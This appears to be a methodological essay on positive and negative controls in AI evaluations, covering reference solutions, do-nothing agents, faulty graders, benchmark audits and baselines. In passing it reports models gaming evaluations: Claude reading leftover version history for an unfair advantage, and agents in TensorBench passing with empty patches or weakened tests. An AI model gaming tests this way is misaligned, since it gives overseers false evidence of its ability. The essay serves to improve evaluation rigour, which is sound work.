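# Control conditions in AI evaluations: what near-perfect and near-zero results show

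## What a control condition is and which faults it can reveal

In an AI evaluation, an AI system is given a task, such as answering a question or fixing a program, and a fixed procedure scores the result. People read the scores as measurements of what the system can do, but the scores also depend on the software that runs the test, which can have bugs. For example, a tool may not work, or a checking script may approve everything it receives.

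A control condition is a run for which the evaluator already knows the correct result. If the run gives a different result, something is wrong with the test, regardless of what the AI system can do. The term also covers a matched version of a task that differs from the original in one respect, so that a difference in score points to that change. "Control" has its experimental meaning here, which differs from its meaning in research on restraining untrustworthy AI systems.

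### The parts of an evaluation

Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms that fit most of these evaluations. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. An attempt, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one run at a task. Evaluators usually make several attempts because a model's output varies between runs. The grader determines whether an attempt passes. It can be a set of software tests, a comparison between the final and correct states of a database, or a second language model acting as judge. Good graders check outcomes. For example, if an agent's final message reports that a flight is booked, a good grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

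Two layers of software surround the model. The evaluation harness sets up the tasks, runs the system under test, grades the results and adds up the score. The agent scaffold lets the model use tools over many steps by passing its requests to a file system or a browser and returning the results. Many authors call the scaffold a harness too, and *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word that way throughout. The difference matters for controls because a fault can occur in either layer, and a control that exercises only one layer cannot reveal faults in the other.

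*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a sound evaluation of agents must meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. When outcome validity fails, the grader passes a wrong attempt (a false pass) or fails a right one (a false fail). Failures of task validity are harder to see, because the agent may complete the task by a shortcut and the grader then correctly reports success. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven.

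*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) plausibly suggests that such faults survive in widely used benchmarks because people treat the grader as the definition of success, so nobody tests it. Chen proposes testing the harness like any other software, and controls are the simplest way to start.

### Positive and negative controls

If an evaluation works, a positive control must pass and a negative control must fail or score no better than chance. The usual positive control is a reference solution, a known correct answer to the task, called an oracle solution or a gold patch in some benchmarks. The usual negative control is a do-nothing agent (also called a null or no-op agent), a program that takes no action and returns an empty answer.

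Laboratory scientists have long used control conditions. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make the bacteria harder to kill with antibiotics. Some wells on the plate receive a candidate compound, some receive an antibiotic already known to block the biofilm completely, and some receive no compound. The antibiotic wells should show 100% inhibition and the untreated wells 0%. If either reading is off, the researchers have reason to distrust the readings for the candidates too.

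Hunter and colleagues distinguish experimental controls from control groups. A control group supplies the comparison that defines an effect. For example, the effect of caffeine on blood pressure is the difference in blood pressure between people who drink ordinary coffee and people who drink decaffeinated coffee. An experimental control checks whether the experiment reproduces something the researchers already believe. Hunter and colleagues also warn that scientists use "negative control" loosely, to mean no treatment, the usual treatment, or a separate population that should not respond. Readers therefore learn little from the label unless the evaluator also says what was run and what result it should have given.

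Epidemiologists adopted the idea for studies that do not assign the exposure at random. In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) proposed it as a tool for detecting confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. For example, today's air pollution cannot cause yesterday's deaths, so if a study links the two, something other than pollution is producing the link. The method is still in use, and Bots, Schultze and colleagues published guidance on it in August 2026 in *Negative controls and how to use them*. However, *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that two biases can cancel each other and produce a control result near zero, so such a result does not prove that the study is free of bias.

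The case for positive controls is clearest in drug trials. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10, is a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Its central concept is assay sensitivity, a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected a drug that does. Patients may have skipped their doses, or so many may have recovered on their own that no drug could have made a difference. ICH lists depression, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which drugs of proven effect often fail to beat placebo, even in well-run trials.

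ICH recommends a third arm to check whether a trial could have detected an effect. Some patients receive the new drug, some a placebo and some an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could detect a working drug, so the failure counts against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has shown nothing about either drug. A trial that finds a difference doesn't need the third arm, because the difference proves that the trial could find one. ICH also makes a point about incentives that applies well beyond medicine. Sloppy work tends to blur differences, so researchers have a stronger motive to avoid it when they hope to show a difference than when they hope to show none.

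The three arms carry over to AI evaluation fairly well. The do-nothing agent corresponds to the placebo, the reference solution to the established drug, and the model under test to the new drug. The analogy fails in one respect. Patients in a trial receive the established drug under the same conditions as the new one, but a reference solution often skips some of the steps a model has to go through to reach the grader, so it can't reveal faults in those steps.

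### One task and four faults

Suppose a file called orders.csv lists three orders, each with a quantity, a price and a total. One row wrongly gives a total of 12 dollars for two items at 5 dollars each. The agent's task is to repair the file, and it has one tool for reading files and one for writing them. After the attempt, a test script checks that quantity times price equals the total in every row. The reference solution is a short script that changes 12 to 10, while the do-nothing agent leaves the 12 in place. In a working evaluation, the reference solution passes and the do-nothing agent fails.

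Suppose first that the test script has a typo in the file name and looks for order.csv. It finds no file and fails every attempt. The reference solution should pass, so its failure reveals the fault. The negative control doesn't reveal it, because the do-nothing agent is expected to fail anyway.

An equally small slip can produce a grader that always passes. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, documentation for a system that runs agents in isolated containers, shows a common pattern in which a test script runs the tests, reads the exit code (the number a command returns when it finishes, zero for success) and writes 1 or 0 as the reward. If a developer inserts a line that prints "tests finished" between running the tests and reading the exit code, the script reads the exit code of the printing command instead, which is practically always zero. Every attempt then earns a 1. The reference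 solution still passes, so only the do-nothing agent exposes the fault, by passing as well. Chen planted always-passing graders in the reward function of a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench and in a small synthetic domain. Only one of the study's eight checks ever detected this fault, the check that an attempt which accomplishes nothing, or merely claims success, must not pass. The check that the reference solution must pass was among the seven that never detected it.

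Now suppose the grader is correct but the write tool is broken. It reports success but saves the file to a temporary folder that the test script never opens. A model that works out the right total and writes it will fail every time. The reference solution still passes because it edits the file directly, and the do-nothing agent still fails, so both controls give the expected result and neither reveals the fault. Real reference runs have this gap too. Harbor's oracle agent copies the solution folder into the container and executes the script there. To close the gap, the evaluator needs a positive control that uses the same tools as the model, such as a scripted agent that sends the known correct edit through the write tool.

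Ge and colleagues built controls for a similar fault. They asked models to write agent scaffolds, then ran each scaffold with a scripted mock model. In one test, the mock model uses the scaffold's read tool to open a link that leads outside the permitted workspace, and the scaffold passes if the outside file's content does not appear. A read tool that cannot read anything would also pass. Ge and colleagues call this a vacuous pass and guard against it with positive controls, which check whether the feature could have been observed. If the control fails, the test case counts as failed. A broken tool lowers the score in the orders task, but without the positive controls it would raise the score in this test. The direction depends on whether a task requires that something happen or that it not happen, and many safety tests require that something not happen.

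The remaining fault is an answer that the agent can read. Say the developer copied the whole test folder into the agent's container, and the folder includes a corrected orders.csv. A model can pass by copying that file, without doing any arithmetic. The reference solution still passes and the do-nothing agent still fails, because neither uses the copied file, so these controls don't reveal the leak. Such leaks do happen. Harbor reports that task writers for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, sometimes copied the tests into the container by accident. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left from earlier attempts. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, which left the correct answers in the processor's memory where a submitted program could reach them. Developers can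 check for a leak by also running the model on a matched version of the task without the stray file. If the model scores lower on that version, it was probably using the file.

| State of the evaluation | Reference solution (should pass) | Do-nothing agent (should fail) | Model that can do the task | Model that cannot | Which control exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | passes | fails | passes | fails | no fault to expose |
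| Grader always fails | **fails** | fails | fails | fails | positive control |
| Grader always passes | passes | **passes** | passes | passes | negative control |
| Write tool broken | passes | fails | fails | fails | neither |
| Answer readable | passes | fails | passes | passes if it finds the file | neither |

Correct results in both control columns rule out a grader that gives every submission the same verdict. They don't reveal a broken tool that stops a model from completing the task honestly, or a leaked answer that lets it pass without doing the work. In both cases, the control results are the same as for a sound evaluation.

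Graders can also be wrong about only some attempts. The invented test script has this flaw because it checks that every row adds up, so an agent that deletes the bad row will pass. Neither control would reveal this, but a further negative control would if it used a deliberately wrong repair that deletes the row and must fail. A grader can also be too strict, which can be just as hard to spot if the reference solution happens to have the exact form the grader expects. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

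### Two results at the floor

The floor of an evaluation is the lowest score it can meaningfully give. It is zero for the orders task and about 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options, because guessing succeeds that often. The ceiling is the highest score an evaluation can give, and the evaluation cannot distinguish between systems that reach it. If the do-nothing agent and a new model both score zero on a hundred tasks like the orders task, their scores mean different things.

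A negative control that scores at the floor shows that the harness gave no credit for that kind of empty attempt. If a tested model scores at the floor, the result shows only that the model did not succeed with the particular scaffold, tools, instructions and number of attempts it was given.

An evaluation result describes a model in a particular setup. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) compares agent evaluation to wind tunnel testing. Matching the flow and mounting makes a comparison of two airfoils fair, but the readings don't guarantee how either will perform under untested conditions. The setup of an AI evaluation includes elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. With poor elicitation, a model can score near zero on tasks that it could otherwise do.

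The do-nothing agent's zero also doesn't make the model's zero more convincing. In the table, the do-nothing agent fails both when the evaluation is sound and when the grader rejects everything. An evaluator who wants to read the model's zero as a sign of inability has to show that a success would have registered, as ICH asks of a drug trial that finds no difference. Showing this takes a positive control, preferably one that uses the same tools as the model.

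## Checking that a correct answer passes

The easiest positive control, and the first to run, is the reference solution on every task. Repeating that run finds tests that give different results for the same answer. The next step is to submit correct answers that differ from the reference, and the last is to run a model whose score on the benchmark is already known. The later steps take more work, but they check parts of the evaluation that a reference solution doesn't exercise.

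### Running the reference solution

The reference solution should run in the same containers as the model, under the same processor, memory and time limits, and go through the same grader. If the evaluator uses a faster machine or calls the grader directly, a pass doesn't show that the model's setup works. For example, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, reports that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python projects, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

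In Harbor's format, each task is a folder with an instruction, a container definition, a test script and a solution script. The command `harbor run -d terminal-bench@2.0 -a oracle` runs Terminal-Bench 2.0's solution scripts in place of a model. Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* uses this command to check that the software is installed correctly. To test a model, the user names a different agent and a model in the same command, and the tasks and test scripts stay the same.

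Anyone who converts another benchmark to Harbor's format must first get 100% with the oracle agent. Terminal-Bench has the same rule for its own conversions. According to Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)*, a failure can come from a mistake in the conversion, a bug in the reference solution, or a broken container or test. Running the solution on the original benchmark helps tell these causes apart, because a solution that fails there too was probably faulty before the conversion. Harbor asks contributors to propose simple fixes to the original benchmark's maintainers, and to document and exclude tasks they can't reliably fix, so the 100% covers only the tasks that remain.

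Some benchmarks come without solutions. Harbor suggests that contributors write them with the help of AI and reuse agents' successful attempts. Reusing attempts saves work, but it makes the control partly circular, because the grader has already passed the answer that is supposed to test it. If the grader wrongly passed an incomplete attempt, that attempt becomes the reference solution and keeps passing. Somebody needs to confirm that the answer is right without relying on the grader.

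How the solution reaches its answer also matters. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, draws on experience with Terminal-Bench and advises task writers to solve the problem the way an agent would. If the task is to diagnose a faulty system, the solution should run diagnostic commands before making the repair. A solution that goes straight to the repair may rely on information an agent has no way to get. One of Bercovich's warning signs is an encryption task whose solution has the key from the start. That solution would pass even if no agent could find the key.

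Two recent benchmarks hold their reference solutions to this standard. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks, uses an agent to replay each solution step by step in the same browser environment the tested agents will use. The replay fails if, for example, a step refers to a button that never appears on the page. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests whether agents can work things out by experiment. Its reference solution must take every reading from the instruments, without access to the hidden parameters. A reference solution of this kind would also expose the broken write tool in the orders.csv task.

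One pass per task isn't enough, because some tests are unstable. A scripted reference solution normally does the same thing each time, so if the verdict changes between runs, the likely cause is the container, the network or the grader. Bercovich's standard is that hundreds of reruns of the grader should produce no failures from crashes or short time limits. If a test wrongly fails a correct answer 2% of the time, a single reference run has a 98% chance of missing the problem, while a hundred independent runs have about an 87% chance of revealing it at least once. Regrading a saved result repeatedly takes little compute but tests only the grader, so some repeats should start from a fresh container.

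Tasks can also break after release, when a software package changes or an outside website goes offline. Bercovich therefore rules out software dependencies without fixed versions and live external services. If a benchmark has either, an old reference run is weak evidence that the tasks still work, so the evaluator should repeat the reference run alongside the model's run. Trouble can also be specific to one hosting service. Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a comparison that left out one of the 500 problems because it was a recurring outlier on the cloud service Daytona.

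### What a 100% result leaves open

If every reference solution passes repeatedly, each task has at least one answer that passes, and the container, grader and scoring code process that answer correctly through to the final score. Other correct answers may still fail. The instructions may omit something an agent needs, or the scaffold may not give a model the tools and time to do the work. Anthropic mentions incomplete instructions in Terminal-Bench, where a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one particular place. Whoever wrote the reference solution knows the location, so the reference run wouldn't reveal the omission.

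Two OpenAI audits give a sense of how common such faults are. The first covers SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, the model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the fix. The hidden tests come from the pull request, the package of changes the project's developers used to resolve the issue, and their fix is the reference patch.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the description, and another 5.1%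 had other faults.

One of the rejected solutions concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of pylint, called pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes, but it ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The person who reported the issue wanted a parameter marked as text to appear in the diagram as "a : String". The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports but the issue never mentions. Suppose a model repairs the diagrams correctly but puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`. When the grader loads the test file, the import fails before any diagram is tested, and the repair counts as a failure. The reference patch avoids this error because it defines `get_annotation`.

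In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers fixed three issues in one pull request. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The reference patches in SWE-bench Verified should pass by design, because the benchmark uses tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, but OpenAI doesn't report a fresh run of them. Harbor offers indirect evidence that they pass, since its rules require a 100% oracle result and its version includes all 500 problems, even the faulty SymPy one. However, its page reports only model scores. A rerun would mainly check the containers, and a pass would be little evidence of the tests' quality, because the benchmark's builders took each patch and its tests from the same pull request.

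The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. A problem that some model has solved isn't necessarily fair, since a model that saw the developers' fix in training can pass a test that fails other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the version of Django, a web framework, that had introduced it.

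OpenAI responded by recommending SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

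That estimate also includes tests weak enough to let incomplete work pass, a fault that negative controls are meant to find. The agents judged weak tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding these leaves about 23% and 25%, so the two reviews were closer on how many tasks are unfair to a model than the headline figures suggest. The subtraction is rough because the engineers could give a task several labels. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an unfair task from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

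OpenAI does not say in its audit whether the reference patches pass in SWE-bench Pro. They probably do, since these tasks also come from the history of real projects.

### Submitting correct answers that differ from the reference

A direct way to check whether a grader is too strict is to give it correct answers in a different form. In the orders.csv task, an evaluator could submit a file that gives the corrected total as 10.00 instead of 10, or one with the rows in a different order. If the instructions allow these answers, they should pass. This kind of control could have caught the CORE-Bench grader that rejected a rounded number. The most useful alternative answers come from people who haven't seen the reference solution, because anyone who has is likely to copy its incidental choices.

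Failed attempts by models are another good source of alternative solutions. Bercovich recommends turning the log of a failed attempt into a solution and stepping through it to see whether the agent made a mistake or the test is faulty. The test is also suspect when several agents arrive at the same "wrong" answer. Sometimes they have all made the same error, but they may instead have read the instructions in a sensible way that the task's author hadn't considered.

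When it is unclear whether agents fail because of the grader or because the task is hard, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instructions, such as the name of the method to use. If an agent still fails, the grader needs a closer look. If it now passes, the grader accepts at least one answer reached by that method. If one added sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the task was mostly testing whether the agent knew the information in that sentence. For the pylint problem, the sentence would be "call the helper function `get_annotation`".

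After preliminary runs of *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, its developers inspected the failures and corrected tests that rejected valid implementations or that the reference solution failed. They also clarified instructions and edited one reference solution. They then froze the tests and reran every configuration on every task, so no score came from an earlier version of a test. Evaluators should also rerun the reference solution after any such change, because a repair can make a task impossible.

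No number of alternative correct answers can prove that a grader accepts them all, but trying a handful will often reveal the common faults, such as requiring specific names, specific paths or excessive numerical precision. Anyone who loosens a test in response also has to check that wrong answers still fail.

### Running a model whose score is already known

Most reference solutions don't call a language model, so running them doesn't test whether the prompt reaches the model intact, whether the reply comes back complete, or whether the scaffold works. To check these, the evaluator can run a model that has a trustworthy published score and see whether the new setup reproduces that score.

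Harbor requires this check for converted benchmarks and calls it a parity experiment. Contributors run the same agent and model several times on both the original benchmark and the Harbor version, then compare the averages. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0% with an older conversion and 68.6% with Harbor's, a difference of seven problems. GPT-5 mini had an official score of 56.3%, and three Harbor runs averaged 54.5% with a standard error of 0.7 points. That standard error implies single runs typically vary by about 1.2 points. If the official score comes from one run, chance could easily explain the gap.

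Evaluators need to decide in advance how close is close enough. When Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, it divided the difference by the standard error of its own score:

z = (reported score − measured score) / standard error

At the usual 5% significance level, the two scores count as different if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Epoch's standard errors were around 2 to 3 percentage points, so the test detects only differences of more than about 4 to 6 points. It would usually miss a fault that lowers a model's score by 2 points.

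The scaffold has to match too. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tried to reproduce OpenAI's reported scores for three models. It ran the models with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and with Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold that offers only a command line.

| Model | Score reported by OpenAI | CAIS with Codex CLI | CAIS with Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
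| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

With Codex CLI, the smallest model came within 0.3 points of its reported score and the other two fell 3 to 4 points short. If CAIS had run only Terminus-2, it would have seen a 15-point gap for the smallest model and might have searched its setup for a nonexistent bug. The remaining shortfall is hard to interpret because CAIS had blocked access to GitHub and to the projects' version history, where agents can find the developers' fixes. This may have made its test harder than the one used for the published scores.

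The largest discrepancies can come from the service that runs the model. Many companies host the same open model and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else constant. It averaged four runs for each provider, retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. Scores differed between providers for every model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives values from Epoch's chart for GLM-4.6, which scored about 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst. In a separate test of another open model, changing the prompt and the sampling settings moved the average only between 74% and 80%, a range that Epoch could not distinguish from chance.

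Epoch traced the differences to several faults. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut them off early, sometimes because their length limits were lower than advertised. With gpt-oss-120b, Amazon's Bedrock service did not correctly receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. That last fault would be easy to miss in a single run, so it is useful to compare settings that should give different results.

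Because Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, the gap for GLM-4.6 partly measures how reliable the services were. Epoch chose this rule to compare providers and, except in pathological cases, removes all errors before it publishes a model's score. An evaluator who overlooked the errors could still have concluded that GLM-4.6 barely beat guessing, which would score 25%. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes similar results that the firm Artificial Analysis measured for gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition.

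Reproducing a known model's published score is least helpful as a check when the model being evaluated is new. Epoch found that providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so a correct score for an old model doesn't guarantee that the same provider is running a new one properly. The developer's own API can serve as a reference for a new model, although some evaluators avoid it to keep private test questions secure. Matching a published score also doesn't reveal faults that both setups share. The pylint test rejects the same correct solutions wherever it runs, so it lowers both the published and the reproduced score.

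### Testing that something did not happen

If a test is passed when something doesn't happen, a broken tool can produce a pass. The positive control for such a test has to show that the event could have happened and that the evaluator would have detected it.

The link test in Doc2Harness, a benchmark by Ge and colleagues, shows how such controls work. The benchmark checks for effects in four places: the requests sent to the model, the files on disk, the program's exit code and the output of commands. In the link test, the read tool tries to open a symbolic link (a small file that points to another file) that leads outside the workspace. The test passes only if the outside file's content does not appear in the requests sent to the model afterward.

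This test has two controls. The first opens the same link with the scaffold's bash tool, which runs ordinary commands and isn't subject to the restriction. Bash must be able to read the content; otherwise, the link may be broken. The second uses the read tool to open a link to a file inside the workspace. That file's content must appear in the requests, which rules out a read tool that returns nothing and a scaffold that refuses all links. The test passes only if both controls also pass.

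| How the scaffold behaves | Read tool, link to outside file | Bash tool, same link | Read tool, link to inside file | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only outside files | content absent | readable | content appears | pass |
| Read tool returns nothing | content absent | readable | **content absent** | fail |
| Refuses every link | content absent | readable | **content absent** | fail |
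| Blocks outside files, but bash tool is broken | content absent | **not readable** | content appears | fail |
| Blocks nothing | **content appears** | readable | content appears | fail |

Without the controls, the first four scaffolds would all pass. Other tests need a simpler control that opens an ordinary file with the read tool and confirms that its content reaches the model, because checking the requests is useless if file content never gets there. Of the 328 tests in Doc2Harness, 130 depend on at least one control. Scaffolds earn no points for passing controls.

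Because of this strictness, the scaffold with the broken bash tool in the table fails even though it restricts the read tool correctly. The control can't confirm that the link works. The control that opens an outside link covers six tests, so one defect in the bash tool can make a scaffold fail all six. Ge and colleagues accept some false fails to get fewer false passes. That is reasonable when a pass is meant to show that a restriction works, but it makes the total score a less exact count of the features that a model built correctly.

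## Checking that no work earns no score

Negative controls vary widely in the compute and effort they require. A do-nothing agent requires the least because it makes no model calls, and random or constant answers require little more. Running a model with part of the task removed requires about as much as an ordinary evaluation. Building tasks that no honest attempt can pass takes the most effort.

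### An agent that does nothing

A do-nothing agent should score zero on any task that requires a change or an answer. If it passes, the grader's conditions usually held before the agent started. The fix is to add a test that fails on the starting state, as in SWE-bench Verified.

Evaluators should read the results task by task, because a low overall score is easy to dismiss. A do-nothing agent that passes 5 of 500 tasks scores only 1%, but each of those five tasks gives credit for no work.

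In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in a framework for tensor computation, agents can add or edit tests. Two language models judged all 1,393 runs, looking for tricks such as an empty or cosmetic patch on a task that needs new code. For five of the seven agents, they found tricks in 1.5% of runs or fewer. The paper treats the pass rates of the other two, Qwen3 (22.1%) and Gemini 3.1 (31.7%), as loose upper bounds, because meaningless added tests, weakened old tests and empty patches can all get a run through the test suite. A do-nothing run would identify the tasks that an empty patch passes, without a judge.

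A grader that gives no credit to an agent that returns immediately may still reward one that does no work but submits every file in the expected format, so it is useful to test the second kind of agent too. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates, and submits the records with a description and a log. An empty data file with a well-formed description and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. The grader compared the number of rows with the number declared in the submission and never checked the values.

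ComtradeBench also failed a control that used no language model. A rule-based script scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had little left to do. Zhang and colleagues handed these decisions to the model and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a comparison of seven models, all seven still tied when the new grader was used with the old scaffold.

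### The τ-bench airline result

The best-known failure of the do-nothing control comes from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent reads and changes a database through tools and has to follow a written company policy. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the grade for an attempt as a product:

reward = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required text. Each is 0 otherwise.

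Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. A good agent looks up the booking, sees the ticket type and declines, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so its r_action is 1. The task has no required text, so its r_output is also 1, and the agent passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks in this way by doing nothing. A separate fault lets an agent pass by printing the whole database, but this raises the airline figure only to 40%.

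Summaries disagree about which models the do-nothing agent beat. Zhu and colleagues name only an agent based on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's 35.2% was the highest airline score among the twelve models in *τ-bench*, so the do-nothing agent beat all twelve. The published summary of a later talk, *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), lists o3-mini, but in the transcript Kang names o4-mini-high. The spoken version fits the results in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), where o4-mini at high reasoning effort scored 18% with a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort also scored below the do-nothing agent there, at 30%, while Claude Opus 4 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%.

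The do-nothing agent looks even better on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of consistency, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. An agent whose results vary scores lower as k grows. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 60% of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. The do-nothing agent gets the same result on every attempt, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k.

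### Scoring tasks where the agent should do nothing

A customer-service agent should not grant every refund, so a benchmark needs some tasks where the agent should refuse the request. Deleting those tasks would favor agents that always comply.

This justifies including the tasks, but combining them with the others in a single score hides which kind the agent passed. Claude Opus 4.1's 54% corresponds to 27 of 50 tasks. If it passed all 19 tasks that reward inaction, it passed only 8 of the other 31, or 26%. If it failed all 19, it passed 27 of the other 31, or 87%. For the same reason, a model that scores 30% isn't necessarily worse than one that does nothing, since it may have completed bookings that a do-nothing agent never could.

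The simplest fix is to report two scores, one for tasks that need a change or an answer and one for tasks where the agent should leave everything alone. The do-nothing agent then scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so readers can see that it isn't a competent airline agent.

The grader could also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable, which would make it harder to get credit for a refusal by accident. But a test that accepts only one wording will fail agents that refuse politely in other words. Other tests are too lenient. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark's judging model accepts an empty reply to them.

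Matched pairs take more work but give a cleaner result. The evaluator writes the same refund request twice, once for a refundable ticket and once for a non-refundable one, and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that never acts fails the refundable version, and an agent that always grants refunds fails the non-refundable version, so both score zero. An agent that decides by coin flip scores about 25%.

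### Random and constant answers

An agent that always answered "change nothing" did well on τ-bench because that answer was often correct. In question-answering tests, the controls for this familiar problem are a program that guesses at random and programs that always give the same answer.

A random guesser should score close to chance but will rarely match it exactly. On GPQA Diamond, where chance is 25%, the standard error of a random guesser's score is about 3 points, so a score from roughly 19% to 31% is normal. A score well outside that range suggests a fault in the answer key or in the code that reads the answers.

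For a more exact check, an evaluator can answer A to every question, then B, then C, then D. If every question has one correct option, the four scores must add up to 100%. A higher total means that the grader accepts more than one option for some questions, and a lower total means that some questions can't be passed. If the total is 100% but always answering C scores 40%, the correct answers are unevenly distributed across the four letters, and shuffling the options fixes this.

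Shuffling doesn't help when the answers themselves are uneven, as in many yes-or-no tests. The floor is then the share of the most common answer, called the majority baseline. If the correct answer is yes for 250 of a test's 400 questions, always answering yes scores 62.5%. A score of 60% is therefore no evidence that a model can do the task, even though it is well above 50%.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of giving the common answer:

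balanced accuracy = (accuracy on yes-questions + accuracy on no-questions) / 2

Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on this measure, whatever the mix of questions. But a system can strongly prefer one answer without the average showing it, so the lower of the two accuracies is worth checking too. The table shows four invented systems on the 400-question test.

| System | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Lower of the two accuracies |
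|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 62.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Right on 240 yes-questions and 30 no-questions | 67.5% | 58% | 20% |
| Right on 175 yes-questions and 105 no-questions | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last two systems differ by only 2.5 points in ordinary accuracy. One answers yes to most questions, and the other is equally good at questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no.

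Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, use a rule that combines these floors. Their preprint comes from a company, OneBit AI, and studies a small language model after heavy compression. They count a task as evidence of ability only if the model passes two thresholds, where SE is the standard error:

accuracy > max(chance, majority baseline) + 2 × SE

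balanced accuracy > chance + 2 × SE

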